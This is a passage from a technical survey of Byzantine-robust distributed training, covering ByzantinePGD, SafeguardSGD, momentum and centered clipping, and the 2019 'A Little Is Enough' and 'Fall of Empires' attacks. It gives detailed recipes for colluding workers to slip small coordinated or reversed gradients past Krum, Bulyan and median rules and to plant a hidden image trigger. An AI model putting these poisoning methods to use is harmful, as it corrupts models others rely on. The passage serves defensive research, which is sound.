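The proof compares two runs that start at slightly different positions along the direction of downward curvature. On ½(x² − λy²) with learning rate γ, each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 + γλ, while the adversary can reduce it by at most 2γΔ. A gap larger than 2Δ/λ therefore grows exponentially, and at least one run must move away from the saddle point. The starting points from which the adversary can keep a run near the saddle point form a thin slab. With the radius that Yin and colleagues choose, this slab fills at most half of the ball of possible starting points, so each attempt escapes with probability at least ½, and the probability that twenty attempts all fail is less than one in a million.

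For a general loss, the curvature can change as the parameters move, which limits how small a downward curvature the method can detect. Setting L and ρ (the bound on how fast the curvature changes) to 1 gives a rough estimate of this limit. At a saddle with downward curvature λ, the slab is about Δ/λ thick, so the jump needs a radius of about √d·Δ/λ. The jump may raise the loss by roughly the square of this radius, dΔ²/λ². The downward curvature is reliable only over a distance of about λ, and following it that far lowers the loss by about λ³. This decrease exceeds the possible increase only if λ⁵ > dΔ², or λ > Δ^(2/5)·d^(1/5).

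The theorem has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, ByzantinePGD outputs a point where

- the gradient has length at most 4Δ, and
- no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −1900(√ρ + L) · Δ^(2/5) · d^(1/5) · log(10/Δ).

The number of rounds is of order 1/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, which is about as many as gradient descent takes to reach a gradient of length Δ without Byzantine workers.

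### A limit for every method that sees only the aggregate

Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if all it receives is a gradient with an error of up to Δ. Consider the losses

Q(w) = Δ^(3/2) · sin(w/√Δ + s),

which differ only in the shift s. Their slope never exceeds Δ, so the adversary can return zero at every point. The method then learns nothing about s, and its output can't depend on it. For any output, there is some s for which the slope at that point is Δ/√2 and the curvature is −√Δ/√2. With Δ = 0.01, for example, this is a ripple 0.001 high, and the method might stop where the curvature is about −0.07.

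Therefore, no method can guarantee a gradient shorter than Δ/2 or a curvature above −√Δ/2. ByzantinePGD matches the gradient limit up to a constant, but its curvature tolerance grows as Δ^(2/5) instead of Δ^(1/2). For Δ = 10⁻⁶, the two rates give 0.004 and 0.001, ignoring constants and dimension. Yin and colleagues did not know whether this gap could be closed.

### Which rules supply a small enough Δ

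They give Δ for three rules. The bounds for the marginal median and the trimmed mean come from their 2018 paper. With iterative filtering, which Zhu and colleagues took up in 2022, Δ grows more slowly with the number of parameters. That bound assumes that at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine and that the gradient distribution has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The curvature guarantee becomes trivial when Δ is larger than about 1/√d, because the Hessian of an L-smooth loss never has an eigenvalue below −L. The proof uses this fact in that case. The table gives the amount of data needed to bring Δ below 1/√d for a model with a million parameters and 1,000 workers, 100 of them Byzantine. It assumes noise of size 1 in each coordinate and ignores constants and logarithms. As before, k is the number of examples per worker.

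| Rule | Δ | Examples per worker for Δ < 1/√d |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal median | √d · (f/n)/√k + d/√(nk) + √d/k | 10¹⁵ |
| Trimmed mean | d · (f/n)/√k + d/√(nk) | 10¹⁶ |
| Iterative filtering | √(f/n)/√k + √d/√(nk) | 10⁹ |

Even filtering would need a trillion examples in total, and the published constants make the requirement far stricter. Even with a single parameter and ignoring the √ρ term, Δ must be below about 10⁻¹² before the theorem improves on −L. Yin and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants, and a sharper proof would surely reduce them, but the dependence on d would remain. So for large neural networks, the theorem shows how a defence against the saddle-point attack can work, but it doesn't give a usable guarantee.

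In low dimensions, filtering ranks below the median and the trimmed mean because its error depends on the square root of the Byzantine share, while theirs depends on the share itself. With 1% Byzantine workers, that factor is 0.1 for filtering and 0.01 for the other two.

Even without Byzantine workers, the guarantee for perturbed gradient descent in *Escaping strict saddle points of the Moreau envelope in nonsmooth optimization* (2021) requires highly accurate gradients. The paper's analysis allows a constant error, which may also have a part proportional to the gradient.

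### SafeguardSGD: a record of each worker

The adversary in the lower bound makes the same kind of error in every round, so a server that tracks individual workers can detect it. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) used this idea to build a defence called SafeguardSGD.

Suppose the noise in each worker's gradient has size 1 and 20% of the workers are Byzantine. To hold y at 0.05 in the saddle example, the Byzantine workers must shift the average by 0.05 in every round, so each of their gradients has to be off by 0.25 in the same direction. An error of 0.25 is well within the noise in one round, but over 10,000 rounds it adds up to 2,500, while an honest worker's errors mostly cancel and add up to about 100.

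SafeguardSGD works as follows.

1. For each worker, the server keeps two running sums of the gradients it has sent, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window. Both restart when their window ends.
2. For each window, the server picks a reference worker whose sum lies within a set threshold of the sums of more than half of all workers.
3. It permanently excludes any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the reference in either window.
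4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers, adds a little Gaussian noise and takes a step.

The thresholds grow with the square root of the window's length. With high probability, the server never excludes an honest worker. A Byzantine worker can avoid exclusion by keeping its total deviation below the threshold, but its average deviation per round then has to shrink as the window gets longer. The server needs time proportional to nd per round, compared with n²d for Krum.

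The two windows serve different parts of the proof. The short one ensures that the loss keeps falling while the gradient is large, and the longer one gives the run enough time to leave a saddle point. To show that it does leave, Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare two runs whose random noise is identical except for opposite signs along the direction of downward curvature. At least one of the two runs escapes with probability at least 0.98.

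### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem allows any Byzantine share below one half. Honest gradients must be unbiased estimates of the same true gradient, and their error must never exceed a fixed bound, or must have Gaussian-like tails. Both the gradient and the Hessian must change at a limited rate. With constants and logarithms left out, the number of rounds is

T = ((f/n)² + 1/n) · d · (Q(x₀) − Q*) / ε⁴,

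where Q* is the lowest possible loss. With high probability, at least a constant share of the points visited then have a gradient of length at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below −√ε. The share in the proof is about a quarter, so a randomly chosen point from the run has a fair chance of qualifying, but the theorem doesn't identify which points do.

Unlike the bound for ByzantinePGD, this one has no error floor, so ε can be made as small as desired by training long enough. This is partly because Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that honest workers draw fresh samples in every round, whereas Yin and colleagues assume that they reuse fixed datasets.

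The first factor measures how much the extra workers help. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, it is 0.02, so training takes a fiftieth of the rounds that a single honest machine would need. With 40 Byzantine workers it is 0.17, so training takes about a sixth of the rounds. The factor d is a bigger problem, because for a million parameters and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 200 million rounds for each unit by which the loss must fall. If a small gradient is enough, d drops out of the formula, and the method needs only one window and no added noise.

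SafeguardSGD also requires Byzantine workers to keep the same identity, because an excluded worker that returns under a new name starts with a clean record. Krum and the medians require only that the number of Byzantine workers in each round stay below a limit. As a partial remedy for SafeguardSGD, the server can readmit all workers at the end of each long window, and the analysis still holds within each window.

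### Tests on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 10 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. Krum's theorem doesn't cover 4 Byzantine workers out of 10, so they also tested Krum with 3. Training on the honest gradients alone would reach 91.7% accuracy.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Krum (3 Byzantine) | Geometric median | Marginal median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
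| Small coordinated shift | 91.8% | 22.4% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| Gradient with opposite sign | 92.1% | 70.9% | 59.7% | 22.0% |
| Gradients from flipped labels | 92.4% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 31.9% |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 29.4% |
| Opposite sign, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 28.7% | 23.1% | 21.4% |
| Opposite sign, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 21.6% |

The researchers designed the last two attacks specifically against SafeguardSGD. At a scale of 0.6, the Byzantine workers stayed under the thresholds and lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. At 0.7, SafeguardSGD caught some of them and lost no accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the attack at 0.6 did more damage. Accuracy was 60%, compared with 68% under the small coordinated shift.

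The researchers set SafeguardSGD's thresholds automatically after running the task on an honest worker, which gave it a practical advantage in these tests. A server without a known honest worker would need another way to set them. The tests measured accuracy, not curvature, so they don't show whether the other rules failed near saddle points or for another reason. Allen-Zhu and colleagues themselves note that SGD's ordinary noise is usually enough to escape saddle points in practice.

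### Using curvature directly

Another way to escape a saddle point is to measure the curvature and move in a direction where the loss curves down. In *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2021), each worker computes the gradient and the Hessian on its own data, then finds the step that minimises a local quadratic model of the loss plus a penalty on the cube of the step's length. The server discards the longest steps and averages the rest.

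They prove that within T rounds, training passes a point where the gradient is of order T^(−2/3) and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below about −T^(−1/3). Differences between the workers' data add error terms to these bounds that do not shrink as T grows. The result holds for any Byzantine share up to one half, provided the server discards at least that share of the steps but no more than half.

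It can't be correct in that generality. Suppose 20 workers have identical data, 9 of them are Byzantine, and the server keeps the 10 shortest steps. The Byzantine workers send the honest step reversed and very slightly shortened. The server then keeps all nine Byzantine steps and only one honest step, so the average points uphill in every round. On the loss √(1 + x²), a run that starts at x = 1 moves away from the minimum forever, and its gradient never falls below 0.7. If the server discards only as many steps as there are Byzantine workers, the same attack works when just over a third of the workers are Byzantine.

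The experiments included reversed steps, but at most 20% of the workers were Byzantine, and this reversal doesn't occur at those fractions. On two classification datasets with 123 and 300 features, Ghosh and colleagues' method needed 25% to 48% fewer iterations than ByzantinePGD, counting the workers' local computations.

Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, also estimate the Hessian, but with a robust method. In their setting, the adversary corrupts a share p of the data points instead of controlling workers. Their method reaches points where the gradient is at most of order √p times the gradient noise and the curvature is no lower than about −√p times the Hessian noise. If that noise is bounded in every direction, the number of parameters doesn't affect the error. They call Yin and colleagues'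 guarantee uninformative for many problems because its error bound grows with the number of parameters.

Their method needs a lot of data, on the order of d²/p examples, which is 10¹⁴ for a million parameters and 1% corruption. They also prove a lower bound for a broad class of algorithms, which suggests that no efficient method can avoid the d² factor. The method suits problems such as matrix sensing, the recovery of a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, where every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. If the honest measurements contain no noise and the corrupted share is small enough, it recovers the matrix exactly.

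### Second-order guarantees up to 2026

Most later work on Byzantine workers, including the proof by Roberts and Smyth, went back to first-order guarantees. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* states that its method may get trapped at saddle points and leaves second-order convergence to future work. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) reduced the number of rounds from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻³ with a technique that removes gradient noise. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts an optimiser that orthogonalises its running average of gradients. Both 2026 papers prove only that the gradient becomes small.

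*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) is an exception. It applies a robust mean estimator to the gradients within the framework of Yin and colleagues, and so reaches second-order stationary points.

Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan, the geometric median and mean-around-median still appear to have only first-order proofs. The marginal median and the trimmed mean have a second-order guarantee when combined with ByzantinePGD, but with ordinary gradient descent, either rule can leave training stuck at a saddle point.

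For Krum, such a combination would need only a short additional argument. Suppose every honest worker's gradient is within distance D of the true gradient at every point. Any two honest gradients are then at most 2D apart, so an honest vector's Krum score is at most (n − f − 2) · 4D². A Byzantine winner must score no higher, and at least n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours are honest. The nearest of these is therefore within 2D√((n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 1)) of it, and Krum's output is within

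Δ = D · (1 + 2√((n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 1)))

of the true gradient. For n = 20 and f = 6, this is about 3.6D, and ByzantinePGD's theorem applies with that value. The bound is crude, because D is the error of the worst honest worker and doesn't shrink as more workers join. It also requires each worker to compute its gradient on a large fixed dataset, since the error of a small mini-batch would usually make Δ far too large for the curvature guarantee to mean anything.

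## 2019: small coordinated deviations that pass the rules

Most attacks tested in 2017 and 2018 sent vectors far longer than any honest gradient, or put a huge error in one coordinate. Two papers from 2019 showed that an attack can succeed with an error small enough to fall within the spread of the honest gradients, if all Byzantine workers make the same error in every round.

Guerraoui and colleagues write both attacks in the same form. Every Byzantine worker sends ḡ + ζa, where ḡ is an estimate of the true gradient, a is the direction of the deviation and ζ sets its size. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shifts each coordinate by a multiple of its standard deviation among the workers. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses a = −ḡ, so the deviation points against the estimated gradient.

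### What a constant bias does

If the aggregation rule's output is always off by the same vector b, training follows ∇Q(x) + b, the gradient of a different loss, Q(x) + ⟨b, x⟩. On the loss ½x², a bias of 0.5 makes training settle at x = −0.5 instead of 0, no matter how long it runs or how small the learning rate becomes.

Baruch and colleagues measured how much bias a neural network tolerates. They had all workers shift every parameter by the same number of standard deviations, and the server took a plain average. (Their workers send updated parameters instead of gradients, but the argument is the same for both.)

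| Shift in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation halved the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy fell less on MNIST, probably because workers' gradients vary less on an easy task, so one standard deviation is a smaller shift.

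### How to capture a median

An attacker who controls fewer than half the workers can still set the median of a coordinate if a few honest values lie further out than the false ones. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine, two short of a majority of 26. If they all send the same value v, and two honest values are higher, the 24 copies of v rank 3rd to 26th from the top. The median is the average of the 25th and 26th values, so it equals v.

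The attacker therefore wants the largest v that two honest workers are still likely to exceed. Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. A share 48/50 = 0.96 of this distribution lies below μ + zs when z = 1.75, so all 24 corrupted workers send μ + 1.75s in every coordinate.

This value of z is slightly too high because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest. On average, about one of them exceeds μ + 1.75s, and the probability that at least two do is about 28%. A reviewer, in comments published by NeurIPS (2019), wrote the condition with the number of honest workers instead. This changes the share to 24/26, which lowers z to about 1.43 and raises the probability to about 60%.

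The difference hardly matters if the server uses the marginal median. If too few honest values lie above v, the highest honest values help to determine the median, and they are about as far from the mean as v is. Even if the attacker sent enormous numbers, the median would be the average of the two highest honest values, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Staying inside the honest spread helps the attacker against rules that discard remote values, such as mean-around-median. Baruch and colleagues tested a version of that rule that keeps only the n − 2f values nearest the median. In the example it keeps two values, and both are false whenever the median equals v.

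The attacker needs only μ and s, and can estimate both from the gradients that the Byzantine workers would have sent if honest. With 24 Byzantine workers, the estimate of the mean is typically off by a fifth of a standard deviation. Computing it takes a few passes over 24 vectors, so the attack avoids the heavy computation that El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimated for finding the most harmful acceptable vector. However, a reviewer complained that the submitted paper did not say whether the attackers in its experiments used only their own data.

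### Why Krum and Bulyan accept the same vector

Honest gradients are far apart in high dimension, with an expected squared distance of 2σ² between any two, where σ² is the variance summed over all coordinates. A false vector that deviates from the mean by z standard deviations in every coordinate has an expected squared distance of (1 + z²)σ² from each honest gradient. If z is less than 1, the false vector is closer on average to the honest gradients than they are to each other, so Krum tends to select it even if only one worker sends it.

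Colluders can use a larger z because they send identical vectors, which are at distance zero from each other. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and z = 1, the 39 nearest neighbours of a false vector are its 9 copies and 30 honest gradients. Its score is about 60σ², compared with 78σ² for an honest gradient.

The same calculation doesn't explain all the experiments. On MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers out of 51 and z = 1.5, a false vector would score 84.5σ² and an honest one 74σ², so Krum should reject the attack. But Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the false vectors, possibly because the implementation added up plain distances instead of squared ones. The false vector would then have the lower score, about 46.9σ compared with 52.3σ, and Krum would select it.

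Bulyan uses Krum to select n − 2f vectors and then aggregates them coordinate by coordinate. With 51 workers and f = 12, it selects 27 vectors. If all 12 false vectors are among them, the Byzantine share rises from 24% to 44%, and the attacker again needs only two honest values beyond its own to make the median false. Bulyan then averages the three values nearest to that median, all of which are false. Bulyan still limits how large the error in any one coordinate can be, but this attack works with small errors.

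### The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Baruch and colleagues used the same network architectures as the Bulyan paper. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when 20% of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The losses are relative to the 59.6% accuracy reached without an attack, and the last column gives the resulting accuracy.

| Rule | Relative loss | Accuracy |
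|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Mean-around-median, keeping n − 2f values | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were corrupt. The plain average did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift a value by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which aggregation rule is in use could have one worker send an enormous vector to ruin a plain average and the others send the small shift.

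The shifts in these experiments were larger than the median argument allows. With 10 corrupt workers out of 51, the published formula gives a z of about 0.5, and the version that uses the number of honest workers gives about 0.3. At z = 1, the false values usually move the median towards them, but none of them becomes the median. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how strong an attack should be. *FedSECA* (2024) found the z computed from the number of participants ineffective in its own setting and chose a value by trial.

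The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR-100 and reports that corrupting fewer than 25% of the workers could halve accuracy on all three datasets. The researchers also used small shifts to plant hidden triggers. When CIFAR-10 test images had a bright square in one corner, the model gave more than 80% of them the attacker's chosen label under each of the three defences. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points.

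Other groups reproduced the main effect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that accuracy under the attack peaked at about 80% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, although they used MultiKrum instead of Krum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the gradients in their setup were noisy enough for a substantial shift, and they used this attack as the small coordinated shift in their comparison with SafeguardSGD.

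### Turning the gradient around

Xie and colleagues exploit a weakness in most robust rules, which limit only the distance between the output and the true gradient. When the gradient is shorter than that limit, the output can point in the opposite direction without exceeding it.

In their example for the median, two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2, and three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, the lowest honest value. Its sign is wrong, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

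They also state a theorem for the case n = 2f + 1. If the true slope in every coordinate is smaller than s/√(n − f − 1), where s is the standard deviation of the honest values in that coordinate, then Byzantine workers can make the expected median point uphill. This isn't true for every distribution. Suppose there are three honest workers and two Byzantine ones, and each honest worker sends 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.1 and s is about 1, so the slope is well below the limit of 0.7. But the median always lies between two honest values, so it can't be negative. The proof relies on an inequality that holds for the standard deviation of a sample but not for that of the underlying distribution.

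The conclusion holds with normally distributed noise. If 12 of 25 workers are Byzantine and send very low values, the median is the lowest of the 13 honest values, which averages 1.67s below the true slope. The attack therefore reverses any positive slope below 1.67s, so the theorem, which covers only slopes below 0.29s, greatly understates the danger.

### When Krum returns the reversed mean

In the attack on Krum, every Byzantine worker sends −εV̄, where V̄ is the mean of the honest gradients and ε is positive. Xie and colleagues prove that Krum outputs this vector under the following conditions.

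- The number of workers is n = 2f + 3, the smallest for which Krum's own theorem holds.
- No honest gradient is further from V̄ than the length of V̄.
- Any two honest gradients are at least ε‖V̄‖ apart.
- The number of honest workers is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The proof compares the scores of false vectors and honest gradients. As in the 2018 attack on Krum, only two honest gradients add to a false vector's score, because its other f − 1 neighbours are copies of itself. Each of the two is at most (2 + ε)‖V̄‖ from the false vector, because the distance from −εV̄ to V̄ is (1 + ε)‖V̄‖ and both gradients lie within ‖V̄‖ of V̄. The false vector's score is therefore at most 2(2 + ε)²‖V̄‖². An honest gradient is at least ε‖V̄‖ from every other vector, honest or false, so its score is at least (f + 1)ε²‖V̄‖². If there are enough workers, this lower bound is larger than the upper bound on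 the false vector's score.

For ε = 1, the last condition requires more than 20 honest workers. With 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers, a false vector scores at most 18‖V̄‖² and an honest one at least 19‖V̄‖². Krum therefore outputs −V̄, and every such step goes in exactly the wrong direction.

Together, the second and third conditions set an upper and a lower limit on the noise. In one dimension, no more than three points can lie within distance 1 of their mean and also be at least 1 apart, so 21 honest gradients can't meet both conditions. In high dimensions they can meet both, because honest gradients with independent noise of size σ are all about σ from their mean and √2·σ from each other. For ε = 1, σ must then be between roughly 71% and 100% of the length of V̄.

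The theorem is also least useful where the attack works best. For ε = 0.1 it requires at least 885 honest workers and 882 Byzantine ones, although a short false vector is closer to the honest gradients than a long one. A direct calculation with independent noise gives a better idea of Krum's limits. A false vector scores about 2(σ² + (1 + ε)²‖V̄‖²), while an honest one scores about 2(f + 1)σ² or, if the noise is large enough for false vectors to be among its nearest neighbours, somewhat less. In both cases, Krum selects the false vector if

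σ > (1 + ε)‖V̄‖/√f.

This attack uses the same leeway that El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited in 2018, but it reverses the gradient instead of shifting a single coordinate. With 18 Byzantine workers and ε = 1, it works whenever the noise is at least 47% of the gradient's length.

### The CIFAR-10 tests of the reversed gradient

Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 50 images, and started the attack only after training had made some progress. With 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed for ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack for ε = 10. By the formula above, these attacks need noise of at least 0.33, 0.45, 0.60 and 3.3 times the gradient's length, respectively, to succeed, so the results are consistent with noise that was usually between 0.6 and 3.3 times that length.

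The test of the median used 12 Byzantine workers. The median failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10. Even false gradients of zero stopped progress, because they lie on the far side of the honest mean in every coordinate. The median succeeded only at ε = −10, where the false vectors pointed in the right direction.

These results also explain why earlier tests had been reassuring. The 2017 attack on Krum also reversed the gradient, but made it very long, which corresponds to a large ε. In Yin and colleagues' 2018 experiment with flipped labels, the false gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects on the median partly cancelled.

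The attack depends heavily on controlling almost half the workers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, with ε = 0.1 and 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, accuracy peaked at about 10% for MultiKrum and 20% for the median. With 5 Byzantine workers, the attack had almost no effect. For MultiKrum, the difference comes from the share of false vectors in its average, which covered n − f − 2 vectors in these tests. With 5 Byzantine workers, at least 13 of the 18 averaged vectors are honest, so the output is still about 0.7 times the honest mean. With 11, the average can contain 11 false vectors that nearly cancel the only honest one.

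### Why the convergence proofs still stand

Xie and colleagues point out that neither attack contradicts the earlier theorems. For 39 workers with 18 Byzantine, the factor η in Krum's theorem is about 117, so the noise must be less than 0.85% of the gradient's length. The theorem on the reversed mean with ε = 1 requires noise of about 71%, 83 times as much. If the noise stays at 1, Krum's proof covers training only while the gradient is longer than 117, but the reversal with ε = 1 becomes possible only once the gradient is shorter than about 2.1. As the gradient shrinks and the mini-batch noise remains, training eventually passes both thresholds.

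The theorem for the marginal median doesn't cover the median example either. With three honest workers, it requires the noise to be less than 0.1/√3, or about 0.058, but the standard deviation of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 is 0.2.

The attacks are also consistent with theorems that allow an error floor, which need no such condition. A shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate is an error of length σ. For Krum with 20 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, the repaired 2017 bound allows an error of about 21σ, far more than this attack causes.

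Xie and colleagues propose a new definition of Byzantine tolerance, which requires the rule's expected output to have a non-negative scalar product with the true gradient. This requirement adds little, because condition (i) of the 2017 definition already implies it. The new definition is also too weak to guarantee any progress, since a rule that always outputs zero satisfies it.

The claim that defences fail "outside their working hypothesis" is not a tautology, though a NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether it was. The noise conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a rule might have worked without them. The experiments showed that the rules can fail there, and that ordinary training gives an attacker the chance to make them fail. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found Krum's condition violated in almost every run they measured. They used nearly the same settings as both attack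 papers, and concluded that the conditions probably didn't hold in those experiments either.

Another reviewer asked why Baruch and colleagues hadn't tested Draco, which makes no assumption about the attack. Draco compares repeated computations of the same gradient. Honest copies match, so a false copy can't pass as normal variation among them.

### Larger batches and what they cost

El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that a defender can sometimes stop both attacks just by lowering the noise relative to the gradient. The shift in *A Little Is Enough* is a fixed number of standard deviations, so making batches B times as large shrinks it by a factor of √B.

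Stopping a particular attack may require a much smaller increase in batch size than satisfying the theorem. Suppose 18 of 39 workers are Byzantine and the noise of one worker equals the length of the gradient. By the calculation above, batches about 4.5 times as large would prevent the reversal with ε = 1, while Krum's published condition would require batches 13,700 times as large. In both cases, the batch has to grow further as training proceeds, because each time the gradient halves, keeping the same ratio of noise to gradient takes four times as many examples.

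With a fixed amount of computation, larger batches also mean fewer updates. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023) calculates the batch size that minimises a known convergence bound for a given total number of gradient computations. The best size grows with the cube root of that total and with the share of Byzantine workers. For 50 workers and an aggregation rule whose constant in the formula is 1, raising the Byzantine share from 10% to 40% multiplies the best batch size by about 2.8. Above the best size, the bound gets worse because the lost updates outweigh the reduction in noise.

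Yang and colleagues found in experiments that large batches can also reduce the final model's accuracy, even when no worker is Byzantine. To address this, they divide the aggregated vector by its length, so that the learning rate alone determines the size of each step. They prove that this method converges for non-convex losses, and in their tests it did better than existing methods under crafted attacks.

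Workers can also reuse gradients from earlier rounds to reduce noise without computing larger batches. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) identify the need for low variance as the main weakness of existing defences. They address it by having each worker send a running sum of its past gradients, with less weight on older ones.

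## 2021 to 2026: momentum and the memory of past gradients

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed keeping a running sum of gradients, which reduces noise with less computation than larger batches. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gave another reason to use memory. It proved that, in the worst case, a method that ignores past rounds can't reduce the squared gradient norm below order (f/n)σ², even if all honest workers draw from the same data.

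### Two problems that look the same

The proof constructs two training problems that such a method can't distinguish. Here is a version with one parameter x, 20 workers and f = 6.

- In the first problem, everyone is honest and the loss is ½x² − 0.283x, with its minimum at x = 0.283. Each worker's gradient is x − 3.54 with probability 8% and x otherwise, which averages to the true gradient x − 0.283. The noise has size about 1.
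- In the second problem, the loss is ½x², with its minimum at 0, and 14 honest workers always send x. The six Byzantine workers imitate the first problem. In each round they draw at random how many of 20 workers would have sent x − 3.54 there, and that many of them send it.

In about half of 1,000-round runs, the first problem never produces more than six of the unusual gradients in one round. In those runs, the server receives the same lists of numbers in both problems, apart from their order. The marginal median ignores the unusual gradients and settles at 0, which is wrong in the first problem, while the plain average settles near 0.283, which is wrong in the second. The true gradients of the two problems differ by 0.283 at every point, so whichever point a method chooses, at least one of them has length 0.14 or more there.

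In the general proof, the unusual gradient has probability f/(6n), and the two true gradients differ by σ√(f/(6n)). Karimireddy and colleagues state the result as a gap in the loss of order (f/n)σ²/μ for losses with curvature of at least μ, so the gap is larger on flatter losses. The proof requires f to be at least 4(1 + ln T) for T rounds, or 32 for 1,000 rounds. The example with f = 6 shows that this is more than necessary, but some condition of this kind is needed, because in a long enough run the first problem would produce more than f unusual gradients in one round and could then be told apart from the second.

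As in the saddle example with SafeguardSGD, a consistent error adds up over the rounds, while the noise from honest workers mostly cancels. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the danger as small perturbations hidden in the noise, as in the 2019 attacks, but their construction uses a few large vectors, which the server can observe yet can't safely reject.

A server that tracks which worker sent each gradient can tell the two problems apart. After 100 rounds of the first problem, every worker has sent the unusual gradient about 8 times. After 100 rounds of the second, each Byzantine worker has sent it about 27 times and the other 14 workers have never sent it. The limit therefore applies to any method whose result doesn't change when the workers' vectors are shuffled within each round, which includes Krum, Bulyan and the medians applied to fresh gradients. It doesn't apply to SafeguardSGD,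 which keeps a record of each worker. If different workers could be Byzantine in every round, the limit would apply to every method, so the server has to prevent workers from changing identity, for example by registering them in advance.

### Worker momentum

The server doesn't have to keep the records itself. With worker momentum, each honest worker i keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient gᵢ:

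mᵢ ← β mᵢ + (1 − β) gᵢ, where 0 ≤ β < 1.

A gradient j rounds old has weight (1 − β)βʲ, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). But older gradients were computed at older parameters, and the weighted average age of the gradients is β/(1 − β) rounds. If the true gradient changes by h each round, the running average lags behind it by hβ/(1 − β). The table shows both effects for noise of size 1 and h = 0.001.

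| β | Average age in rounds | Noise in one worker's average | Lag behind the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.07 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

If all honest workers have the same data, momentum's lag is the same for each of them, so it doesn't make them disagree. Byzantine workers can hide only within the disagreement among honest workers, which is 14 times smaller at β = 0.99 than without momentum. A shift that equals one standard deviation without momentum equals 14 with it, so it stands out.

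The lag still makes the update less accurate, but a small learning rate keeps the lag small. With learning rate γ and an update vector of length u, the gradient of an L-smooth loss changes by at most Lγu per round. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lγ, which limits the lag to about one eighth of u. As γ falls, momentum therefore removes the noise that stopped the earlier theorems, while the lag stays a small fraction of the update.

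### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also wanted an aggregation rule whose error disappears as the share of Byzantine workers goes to zero. Krum and the medians don't have this property. For example, if honest gradients follow a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, the mean is 1.5 but the median is about 1.26, and adding workers doesn't remove the difference. In a test without Byzantine workers, the researchers made each digit in MNIST half as common as the one before and gave each of 16 workers one image per batch. With median-based rules, accuracy stopped at 75% because the models learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the images.

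Their own rule, centered clipping, starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's output, and limits how far each vector can pull it:

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

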